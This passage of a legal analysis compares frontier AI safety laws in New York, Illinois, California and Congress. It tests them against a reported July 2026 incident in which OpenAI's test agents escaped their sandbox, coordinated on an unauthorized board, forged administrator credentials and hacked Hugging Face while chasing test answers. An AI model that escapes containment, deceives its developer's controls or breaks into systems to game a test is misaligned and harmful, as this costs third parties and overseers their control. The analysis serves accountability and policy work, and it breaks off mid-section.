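Accounts of the final Act disagree about whether it protects whistleblowers. Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* reports that the Act bars employers from retaliating against employees who make disclosures and lets the attorney general seek injunctions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Act has no whistleblower provisions and requires no independent audits.

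Davis Wright Tremaine is right that the amended Act does not require audits or protect employees. Its ten sections cover definitions, transparency, reporting, loss of equity, other legal duties, scope, exceptions, violations, disclosure statements and rulemaking. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess its models, but it does not have to hire an auditor. The version that passed in June 2025 had no audit or whistleblower provisions either, so Hochul's amendment did not remove them.

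The 2025 version included injunctions, which may explain the confusion about them. Some databases also still show the old text. Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), an online copy of New York's statutes, shows the repealed section with its $10 million and $30 million penalties.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, a general statute, gives employees in the state some protection. It forbids retaliation against workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers former employees and many independent contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. But an engineer who works in San Francisco would normally have to rely on California law.

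The main differences between the two states' laws are as follows:

| Subject | California (SB 53) | New York (final RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the office accepts |
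| Registration and fees | None | Disclosure statement every two years and a share of the office's costs |
| Power to add reporting duties | No general power | Office may adopt rules |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for some safety staff | No provision; general labor law applies |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
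| Reach | No express geographic limit | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Universities | No exemption | Exemption for academic research at accredited New York institutions |
| First annual summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 |

### The oversight office and its rules

New York's new regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that DIGIT has opened an online portal and that its guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries of risks from internal use. Large developers must register by January 1, 2027.

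The office may matter more than the penalties because the penalties are so small. A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could face it. DIGIT, however, can question developers every year, compare their answers, and notice when a new model's report does not match the company's safety framework, a job that no official has in California.

DIGIT can also change what developers must disclose. The Act lets it adopt rules to carry out the law and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. For example, it could require a large developer to report the theft of a model's weights even if no one has been hurt, a duty that lawmakers dropped from the 2025 version. California's legislature would have to pass a new law to add the same requirement.

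Large developers must share the office's costs, so its funding does not depend entirely on the state budget. If the office spent $6 million a year and six companies paid equal shares, each would owe $1 million, the same as the maximum penalty for a first violation.

Other states could benefit from the information DIGIT collects. The Act lets DIGIT pass incident reports to other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange them securely on a platform that financial regulators already use.

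The office seems unlikely to restrain developers much. The Act gives it no power to inspect a company, order a test or delay a release. It can impose its own penalties only for registration violations, at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. For other violations, it must rely on the attorney general, who can seek the same modest sums whether a developer has broken the Act or one of DIGIT's rules. A company that skipped four quarterly summaries might owe $10 million if a court counted each as a separate violation, but a company determined to hide a dangerous model might still prefer to pay.

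Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, September 21, 2026). DIGIT probably could not use its rulemaking power to impose one by itself, because the Act mentions new requirements only for reporting and publication.

Even a rule on stolen weights might face a challenge. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on such restrictions. Developers could argue that lawmakers deliberately removed stolen weights from the list of incidents and that DIGIT may not put them back. DIGIT would have a stronger defense than the council did, since the Act specifically allows for additional reporting.

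Staffing is another concern. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire only about three months before the Act was due to take effect, and the office will have to assess highly technical documents from some of the world's richest companies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

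On balance, the office is more promising than the penalties, but mainly as a way for the state to learn about dangers. Its value will depend on whether it writes demanding rules and whether Congress overrides state laws before it can.

### Illinois adds independent audits

Illinois went further than New York by requiring independent safety audits of frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that it became the first state to do so when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework begin a year later.

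The Act combines California's definitions with New York's 72-hour deadline, registration fees and maximum penalties. Incident reports go directly to the attorney general as well as to the state's emergency management agency. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Act's channel as an advance on California.

From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year:

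1. **Choosing the auditor.** The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. **Examining the company.** The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.
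3. **Writing the report.** The auditor states whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures, and assesses its internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report.
4. **Publishing it.** Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

A developer that fails to get an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Unfavorable audit findings do not themselves carry a penalty, but they may reveal a violation that does. An auditor who can read internal records would be much more likely than a member of the public to discover that a company had skipped a test it promised in its framework. Once the auditor reports the skipped test, the attorney general can sue the company for violating its framework.

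The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements on frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries and honest statements. The auditor does not have to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, so a company that followed a weak framework could pass. This makes the audits easier to carry out but less demanding than those under SB 1047, in which auditors would have assessed whether the developer took reasonable care. The required audit does not cover incident reporting, which is in a different part of the Act.

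According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that there were no standard methods or credentialed auditors for this work. That is a serious problem for judging whether a model is safe, but less so for checking whether a company ran the tests it promised. The industry also has until 2028 to prepare.

Illinois also makes it harder for a weak federal standard to replace its rules. A developer may satisfy the entire Act by following a federal standard that the state has approved, but the standard must include independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires. New York's similar provision covers only incident reports and does not mention audits.

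Illinois's audits could influence enforcement in California and New York. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three states' laws effectively cover every major frontier developer in the world. If a company used the same framework in each state, a published Illinois audit that described a skipped test would also give California and New York officials evidence of a violation. Penalties for a first violation in each of the three states could total $3 million.

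## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach under each law, and the liability bills that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code. The companies' accounts describe no deaths or injuries, but the agents evaded their developer's control, which the state laws list as one way a model could cause a catastrophe. The breach is therefore a useful case for comparing what each law requires of a developer when there is a serious warning but no catastrophe.

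### What happened and who was harmed

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could hack. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off safeguards it uses in its products so the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to the test. No human directed them to do so. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release drove most of the attack, and agents running on the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

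OpenAI asked the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the groups to look only at July 7 to 13. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports METR's finding that more than 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not authorized, and that about 700 carried out the attack.

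OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26 like METR's, describes several earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | Staff trace a security alert to agents misusing an internal software service; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Staff find that someone has taken administrator-level control of the service, and take it offline |
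| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face suffered the most harm. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Cameron, in *The five-day gap*, reports that the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and went to the police. Its customers suffered much less. According to an account in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected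 with hacking tests. The agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform.

The AI LEAD Act and the amended RAISE Act were not in force in July 2026, and SB 53 had been in effect for only about six months. How each would have applied to OpenAI is therefore open to interpretation.

### Suing over a model under test

Under the AI LEAD Act, OpenAI's best defense would have been that no product it had sold caused the breach. Strict liability requires a defect at the time of "sale or distribution", and OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed the research model. The bill's wording is narrower than the summary in Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, which describes the bill as covering defects present at the time of deployment, a word that could include internal use.

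The question is harder for GPT-5.6 Sol because a claimant could argue that the model's tendency to break rules in pursuit of a test score came from its training, and that OpenAI sold customers access to a model with the same training. OpenAI would answer that customers use the model with safeguards that the test version lacked. OpenAI contends in its technical report that its product guardrails would have recognized the agents' activity as unsafe. If that is correct, the product it sold was probably not defective in the way relevant to the claim.

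Even if the claimant won this argument, she could recover only for harm that GPT-5.6 Sol caused, not for the main attack, which the research model carried out. OpenAI reports that agents using GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the break-ins and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

Negligent design would be a better ground. The claimant could argue that OpenAI carelessly trained agents that cheated and then tested them in a weak sandbox. She might cite the more isolated sandboxes and internet restrictions that OpenAI has since introduced as a reasonable alternative design, but federal evidence rules generally bar claimants from using later improvements to prove negligence or a defect.

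The safeguards that OpenAI already had would be more useful evidence. OpenAI could reply that it had to switch them off to measure what the model can do without them. But a monitoring system can alert staff without blocking the agent, so OpenAI could perhaps have monitored the test without distorting the results. Such monitoring is the strongest alternative design available to a claimant, though experts would have to establish that it would have worked at the speed and scale of July's events.

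The harder problem is finding someone with both a right to sue and a substantial loss. The AI LEAD Act is best read as not letting companies sue, so if Hugging Face had spent $2 million on forensic work and new servers, it could not have recovered the money under the bill. An attorney general could have sought damages only on behalf of individuals. An individual who owned one of the five datasets could have sued for financial loss, distress or damage to her reputation, but she would have had little to claim if her dataset contained only answers to a hacking test. On these facts, the bill would probably have produced almost no damages.

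### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

SB 53 was in force, so OpenAI had 15 days to report the breach if it was a critical safety incident involving a frontier model. A leading developer's newest models probably meet the law's training threshold for frontier models, but OpenAI's account of the breach does not establish that the models involved did.

The provisions on stolen weights and loss of control in the statute's definition do not apply because no injuries were reported, and Hugging Face's losses were far too small to count as a catastrophe. The remaining provision covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, and it raises three questions.

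**Deception.** On July 13, agents used forged administrator credentials on OpenAI's own network. That is more clearly deceptive than breaking through a barrier, which can be done openly. OpenAI could argue that the agents fooled a computer and not the company, but this argument is weak because a developer's controls are largely software, and a model will usually subvert them by fooling that software.

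**The exception for tests.** OpenAI was running a hacking test, so it could argue that it had asked for this behavior. But it had asked the agents to exploit particular pieces of software, not to defeat its own controls. The exception would cover an agent that attacked its assigned target, but it should not cover one that forged credentials to take over the company's internal systems.

**Catastrophic risk.** The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could point out that the agents were trying to get test answers and did limited damage. But SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks as a danger, and the breach showed that hundreds of agents could conduct one together. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which would make it difficult for the company to argue that the breach revealed no materially increased risk. A court might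 still want evidence that a similar attack could reach the statute's thresholds for harm.

OpenAI probably had to report the breach, but the question is close. If the company discovered a reportable incident on July 20, the deadline was August 4. These reports are confidential, so the public cannot request a copy to check whether OpenAI filed one. If OpenAI did not file a required report, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty.

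The attorney general could also examine OpenAI's safety framework. If OpenAI promised a specific level of containment there and fell short, he could sue over the broken promise even if the breach was not a critical safety incident.

The final RAISE Act uses the same definition, so the same arguments apply to whether it required a report to New York. If its 72-hour period began on July 20, the report would have been due on July 23, two days after OpenAI told the public.

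The earlier warnings matter more. On July 5, OpenAI staff found evidence of an administrator-level takeover of an internal service that agents had been using. New York's deadline runs from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If the July 5 evidence was enough for that belief, the deadline would have expired on July 8, three days before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. California's 15 days would have run until July 20, after the attack was over. OpenAI would answer that the leaders handling the July 5 response did not then know about the message board or understand its significance. But other staff had known about some of the activity since late May, and a company should not be able to postpone a deadline because its teams failed to talk to each other.

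SB 1047 and the 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered failed controls whether or not a model deceived anyone, so under either one OpenAI would have had much less room to argue that it did not have to report the breach. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the breach shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

### What existing hacking law offers

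The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Among other things, it prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the agents' actions would probably fall under this law if a human had performed them. The law is difficult to apply here, as Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out, because no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

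Schneier asks how the case differs from that of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released the Morris worm as an experiment in 1988 and disabled computers across the early internet. A court upheld his conviction in 1991, even though he had not meant to cause the damage. But Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside a sandbox, so the precedent does not show that OpenAI had the required intent.

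Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) argues that a company could also face liability under section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA, which covers recklessly causing damage, if it disabled guardrails while leaving its models connected to an outside network. The article overlooks the provision's requirement that the defendant *intentionally* access a computer without authorization. Recklessness is enough only for the damage that results from that access. A prosecutor would therefore have to argue that when OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, it was practically certain that agents would enter other companies' systems, and the repairs it had just made suggest otherwise.

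The CFAA also lets any "person" harmed by a violation sue, including a company like Hugging Face. Hugging Face would normally have to show at least $5,000 in losses, including the cost of investigating the attack and restoring its systems. It would also have to prove a violation, including intent. The law bars civil actions for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, which is close to what Hugging Face would be alleging.

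### Whether OpenAI was negligent

A negligence claim under state law does not require intent, but Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI or its human staff were careless. If an OpenAI employee had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an exercise, the company would probably have been liable even if it had supervised him carefully, because employers are responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule does not extend to AI agents, which are neither employees nor legal persons.

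Weil thought proving negligence might be quite difficult. Relaxing the safeguards was not clearly unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew and the value of testing an unrestricted model. There is also no accepted standard of care for containing a frontier model, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

He wrote in July, before OpenAI published its technical report, which makes the case for negligence considerably stronger. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed several signs of models breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on them. The June 27 alert is especially damaging because responders identified the activity and still let the test continue. Even without understanding AI alignment, a jury could ask why OpenAI did not stop the test after the models started attacking the company's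 own systems.

OpenAI has a reasonable defense. Before restarting the tests, it took the affected service offline on July 5, revoked credentials and blocked known weaknesses. The agents then used a different, previously unknown weakness. Whether OpenAI's precautions were enough would depend on how obvious it was that the agents would look for another way out. According to the technical report, agents had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May. If OpenAI knew about that at the time, harm to Hugging Face would have been easier to foresee, but OpenAI may have discovered it only when investigating the July attack.

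Even a successful negligence claim might not cover all of Hugging Face's losses. Courts often refuse damages for purely financial harm when the defendant has injured no one and damaged no property. Hugging Face would argue that altered servers and stolen data amount to property damage, while OpenAI would say that a forensic consultant's bill is a purely financial loss.

Weil proposes strict liability, similar to the rule for people who keep wild animals. The owner of a tiger pays for the injuries it causes even if the cage was well built. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI's sandbox or its response to the warnings was inadequate, but Hugging Face would still have to prove its losses. Weil noted that Hugging Face did not seem inclined to sue.

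### A nonprofit's lawsuit against OpenAI

On September 29, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the breach, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court with the law firm Gerstein Harrow, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The suit names both OpenAI's public benefit corporation and the OpenAI Foundation.

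LASST relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. OpenAI could therefore be liable even if it did not enter Hugging Face's systems itself, but LASST must still show that it acted knowingly. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. A judge would have to decide whether knowing that agents were misbehaving counts as knowingly causing a break-in.

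The complaint also invokes section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 1, 2026. Under that section, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend itself by saying that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Barring this defense does not prove that the company was at fault.

LASST's biggest obstacle may be showing that it has the right to sue. Section 502 gives its civil claim to an owner or lessee who suffers damage or loss, and LASST does not own the computers that the agents attacked. Section 1714.46 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which also fits Hugging Face better than LASST, a nonprofit. LASST will have to persuade the court that some other rule lets it bring the case.

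The group wants a court order to prevent OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Such an order would be more useful against a future catastrophe than damages for the July breach. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### The Senate hearing of September 30

The day after LASST sued, Hawley chaired a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined Hawley's invitation. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

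Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both hold AI companies accountable. He was more cautious about criminal law, because hacking offenses often require proof of intent, a standard lawmakers wrote for human offenders. He urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

Ohm also told senators that the law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or a hostile power exploits them, according to the Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). That is broadly right about federal law, but SB 53 requires a report in a few such cases.

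Other witnesses wanted controls during development. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, recommended placing evaluators inside AI companies to examine models before and during internal use. He also wanted developers to preserve their agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes as it works. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked the government to slow the automation of AI research and shift computing power away from it. Both witnesses' proposals apply to work inside a developer before release, where a damages claim has the least effect.

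Most Republicans on the subcommittee were reluctant to regulate. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China, although Ashley Moody of Florida asked about incident reporting. Democrats favored mandatory standards. Krishnan reported that Blumenthal dismissed the safety pledge AI executives had signed at the White House the day before the hearing, because a company could stop considering itself "morally bound" by it. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

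### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Murphy announced their bill on October 1. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had formally introduced it by then, but Roll Call called Hawley's legislation "upcoming" the same day.

The bill would amend the CFAA and set separate standards for the people who run AI agents and the companies that build them. MeriTalk describes them as follows:

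| Party | Conduct that creates liability | Required knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss | The operator must knowingly run the agent |
| Developer | Failing to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking | The developer must have known, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |

Operators and developers could both face criminal and civil liability. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offense.

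The developer standard is stricter than the one Hawley had previewed. In a Washington Post article on September 29, he proposed liability for companies that design agents "in a reckless fashion", according to MeriTalk. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk. Under the announced bill, a developer could be liable because it should have known what its agent could do and took too little care. This standard is close to negligence, which is a common basis for damages but an unusual one for imprisonment.

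The operator standard is harder to interpret. On MeriTalk's account, the operator only has to know that it is running the agent, and the agent must behave recklessly, although criminal law does not recognize a machine as having a state of mind. According to 葉, the operator must know that the agent will cause damage recklessly, which would protect an operator taken by surprise. If a shop owner used an agent to compare suppliers' prices and it broke into a supplier's database, the owner would be at risk under MeriTalk's version but probably safe under 葉's.

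OpenAI was both developer and operator in July. As a developer, it could not plausibly deny knowing that its agents might be able to hack, because it was testing how well they hacked. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the evidence would be much the same as in a negligence suit: the sandbox, the warnings and the decision to resume testing.

OpenAI knowingly ran the agents as an operator. If the bill measures recklessness by the agent's conduct, the agents' written reasoning would be strong evidence. One agent wrote that an attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then weighed that against its goal of finding the answer. If the bill instead requires that the operator expected such conduct, prosecutors would need the earlier warnings to prove that OpenAI expected it.

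The bill would fit this breach better than the AI LEAD Act in two ways. It does not require the sale of a product, so it would cover an internal research model that counts as an AI agent. And because the CFAA already lets companies sue, Hugging Face could seek its response costs if the bill overrides the CFAA's ban on claims for negligently designed software. Otherwise, developers would argue that the ban still defeats a civil suit over poor safeguards.

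The injunctions could let an attorney general act before any damage occurred if a company was attempting an offense. But an attempt normally requires intent. A developer that carelessly let agents loose would not be attempting to hack anyone, so a court might not issue an injunction until an agent had already broken in. Prosecutors would also need to know about the danger. Neither MeriTalk nor 葉 mentions a duty to report incidents, and OpenAI's July 5 discovery stayed inside the company until after the attack. The bill would work better alongside a law like SB 53 but with a broader definition of an incident.

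The bill could not punish anyone for the July breach, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. It also would not cover a model that helped someone build a biological weapon without hacking a computer.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion article, argues that heavy liability would slow American companies in a race with China. It also compares the bill to making a car manufacturer pay when robbers escape in its car. The comparison has some force when a criminal directs an agent. At the hearing, according to 葉, a cybersecurity executive described an AI model that had guided an attacker into a water utility's control network, and in that case the attacker was the obvious person to blame. But in July, OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face without a person directing them, so punishing only "the people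 who commit the act" would leave nobody to punish.

The phrase "reasonable safeguards" raises a more serious objection. Developers of hacking tools for legitimate security testing know what their agents can do, and they could face prosecution if a jury later found their precautions inadequate. Developers of open-weight models have a similar problem because users can remove the safeguards. The bill could make it very risky to release a capable open-weight model if removable safeguards do not count as reasonable, but if they do, developers could comply by adding protections they know will not last. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by keeping negligence as a basis for civil damages and requiring recklessness for a crime.

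### Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act

The House proposal is less developed. On October 7, Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which is meant to clarify when AI developers are liable for harm their agents cause. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) described a draft to help people harmed by AI systems sue for damages. Trahan had already co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, so she evidently sees lawsuits as a supplement to regulation.

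OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a third party that had not bought anything or agreed to any terms governing the test. A law covering third parties would therefore address a gap in the AI LEAD Act, but only if it lets companies sue as well as individuals.

The CLAIM Act's usefulness to Hugging Face also depends on what a claimant must prove. If Hugging Face must still show a lack of reasonable care, it would face the same dispute over OpenAI's warnings and safeguards as it does now. A strict liability rule, like the one Ohm and Weil favor, would avoid that dispute. The Act would also need to cover financial losses, because Hugging Face probably spent the most on investigating and repairing its systems.

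The objection about competition with China applies to the CLAIM Act too, and would be strongest against a strict liability rule, under which even a careful developer pays. The objection to imprisoning people for carelessness would not apply to a law that provided only for damages.

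## The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks on a federal version of the state design

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop state AI laws without replacing them. They attached a 10-year moratorium to a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The FRONTIER Act, proposed a year later, would override the core of the state frontier laws but turn much of their content into federal law.

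### Executive Order 14365 and the White House framework

Between those two attempts, President Trump tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. According to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), the order also called on Congress to forbid state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". These measures target state AI laws, not ordinary damages suits.

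An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A ruling would have given only a rough indication of whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act would survive a challenge, because Colorado's law dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring.

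The White House has also opposed a frontier bill before it could become law. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as SB 53 does. In February 2026, the White House told a Utah Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

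On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework recommending that Congress bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers. The framework's reason, quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, is that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

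The framework also recommends that states not be able to penalize developers when third parties use their models unlawfully. The law firm Proskauer calls this a liability shield. How much it would protect developers depends on what "penalize" covers. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a pathogen, and the developer had ignored its own staff's warnings. If "penalize" covers only fines, the victims' families could still sue the developer. If it also covers damages, they could not sue under state law, and developers would lose a reason to guard against one of the main ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

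### From the June draft to the July bill

On June 4, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Trump had just set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft's requirements for frontier developers closely followed the laws of California and New York and the Illinois bill, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. (FPF is the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.)

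The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the three states' frontier measures, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the text did not distinguish federalizing from preemption. More than 200 state lawmakers objected. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

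*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills. The draft's safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. The act's text has a July 22 drafting stamp, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the sponsors introduced it on July 23. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach two days earlier.

The July bill would override fewer state laws than the June draft, but the override would have no end date. It would apply to state laws on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. The bill omits the June draft's whistleblower protections, but California's would probably survive because they fall outside those three subjects.

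### What developers would have to do

The U.S. House text sorts frontier developers into three tiers. The large tier has thresholds of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The very large tier above it is for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A startup with $200 million in annual revenue, which has only the lighter duties in California, would therefore count as large if it had spent enough. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them, and so could not cover a dangerous model that took less computing to train.

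| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety framework | Developer chooses what to promise on each subject | Under Secretary sets minimum requirements |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable only if it results in death or injury | Always reportable |
| Loss of control | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
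| Redacted documents | Developer keeps the full text | Developer sends the full text to the Under Secretary |
| False statements | Ban covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Ban covers knowing falsehoods in the report on a new model |
| Outside audits | None | Required for large and very large developers |
| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to $1 million per violation per day, all frontier developers |

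The minimum requirements could keep developers from promising too little, but how far they would do so depends on the Under Secretary. The Act requires only that the rules address each subject a framework has to cover, so the Under Secretary could require particular safeguards or merely more detail.

Under the Act's wider definition of an incident, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control in July even though no one was hurt, and whether or not the agents had deceived the company, provided that the models were frontier models. The duty to report might have begun in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. But the Act does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI could have argued that one agent getting past one barrier did not qualify.

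The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk also covers a model's help with a "cyber weapon", a term the Act does not define. The Act could therefore cover a blackout caused by criminals who used a model's code but approved each step themselves, if the code counted as a cyber weapon and the help was not publicly available. SB 53 probably would not cover such a blackout.

The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements is weaker than those in the state laws. If an executive knew that a model could help someone make a nerve agent and told reporters that it couldn't, she would violate SB 53. She would violate the federal bill's ban only if the company's report on the model contained the same false statement.

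The daily penalties could add up to much more than California's. A company that went 100 days without publishing a framework could owe $100 million, while a California court might treat the same lapse as a single violation, with a penalty capped at $1 million. The U.S. attorney general, or any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the federal reports, could also seek an injunction to make the company comply.

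### Compliance audits and judgments about safety

Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own framework, much like the audits in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The process works as follows:

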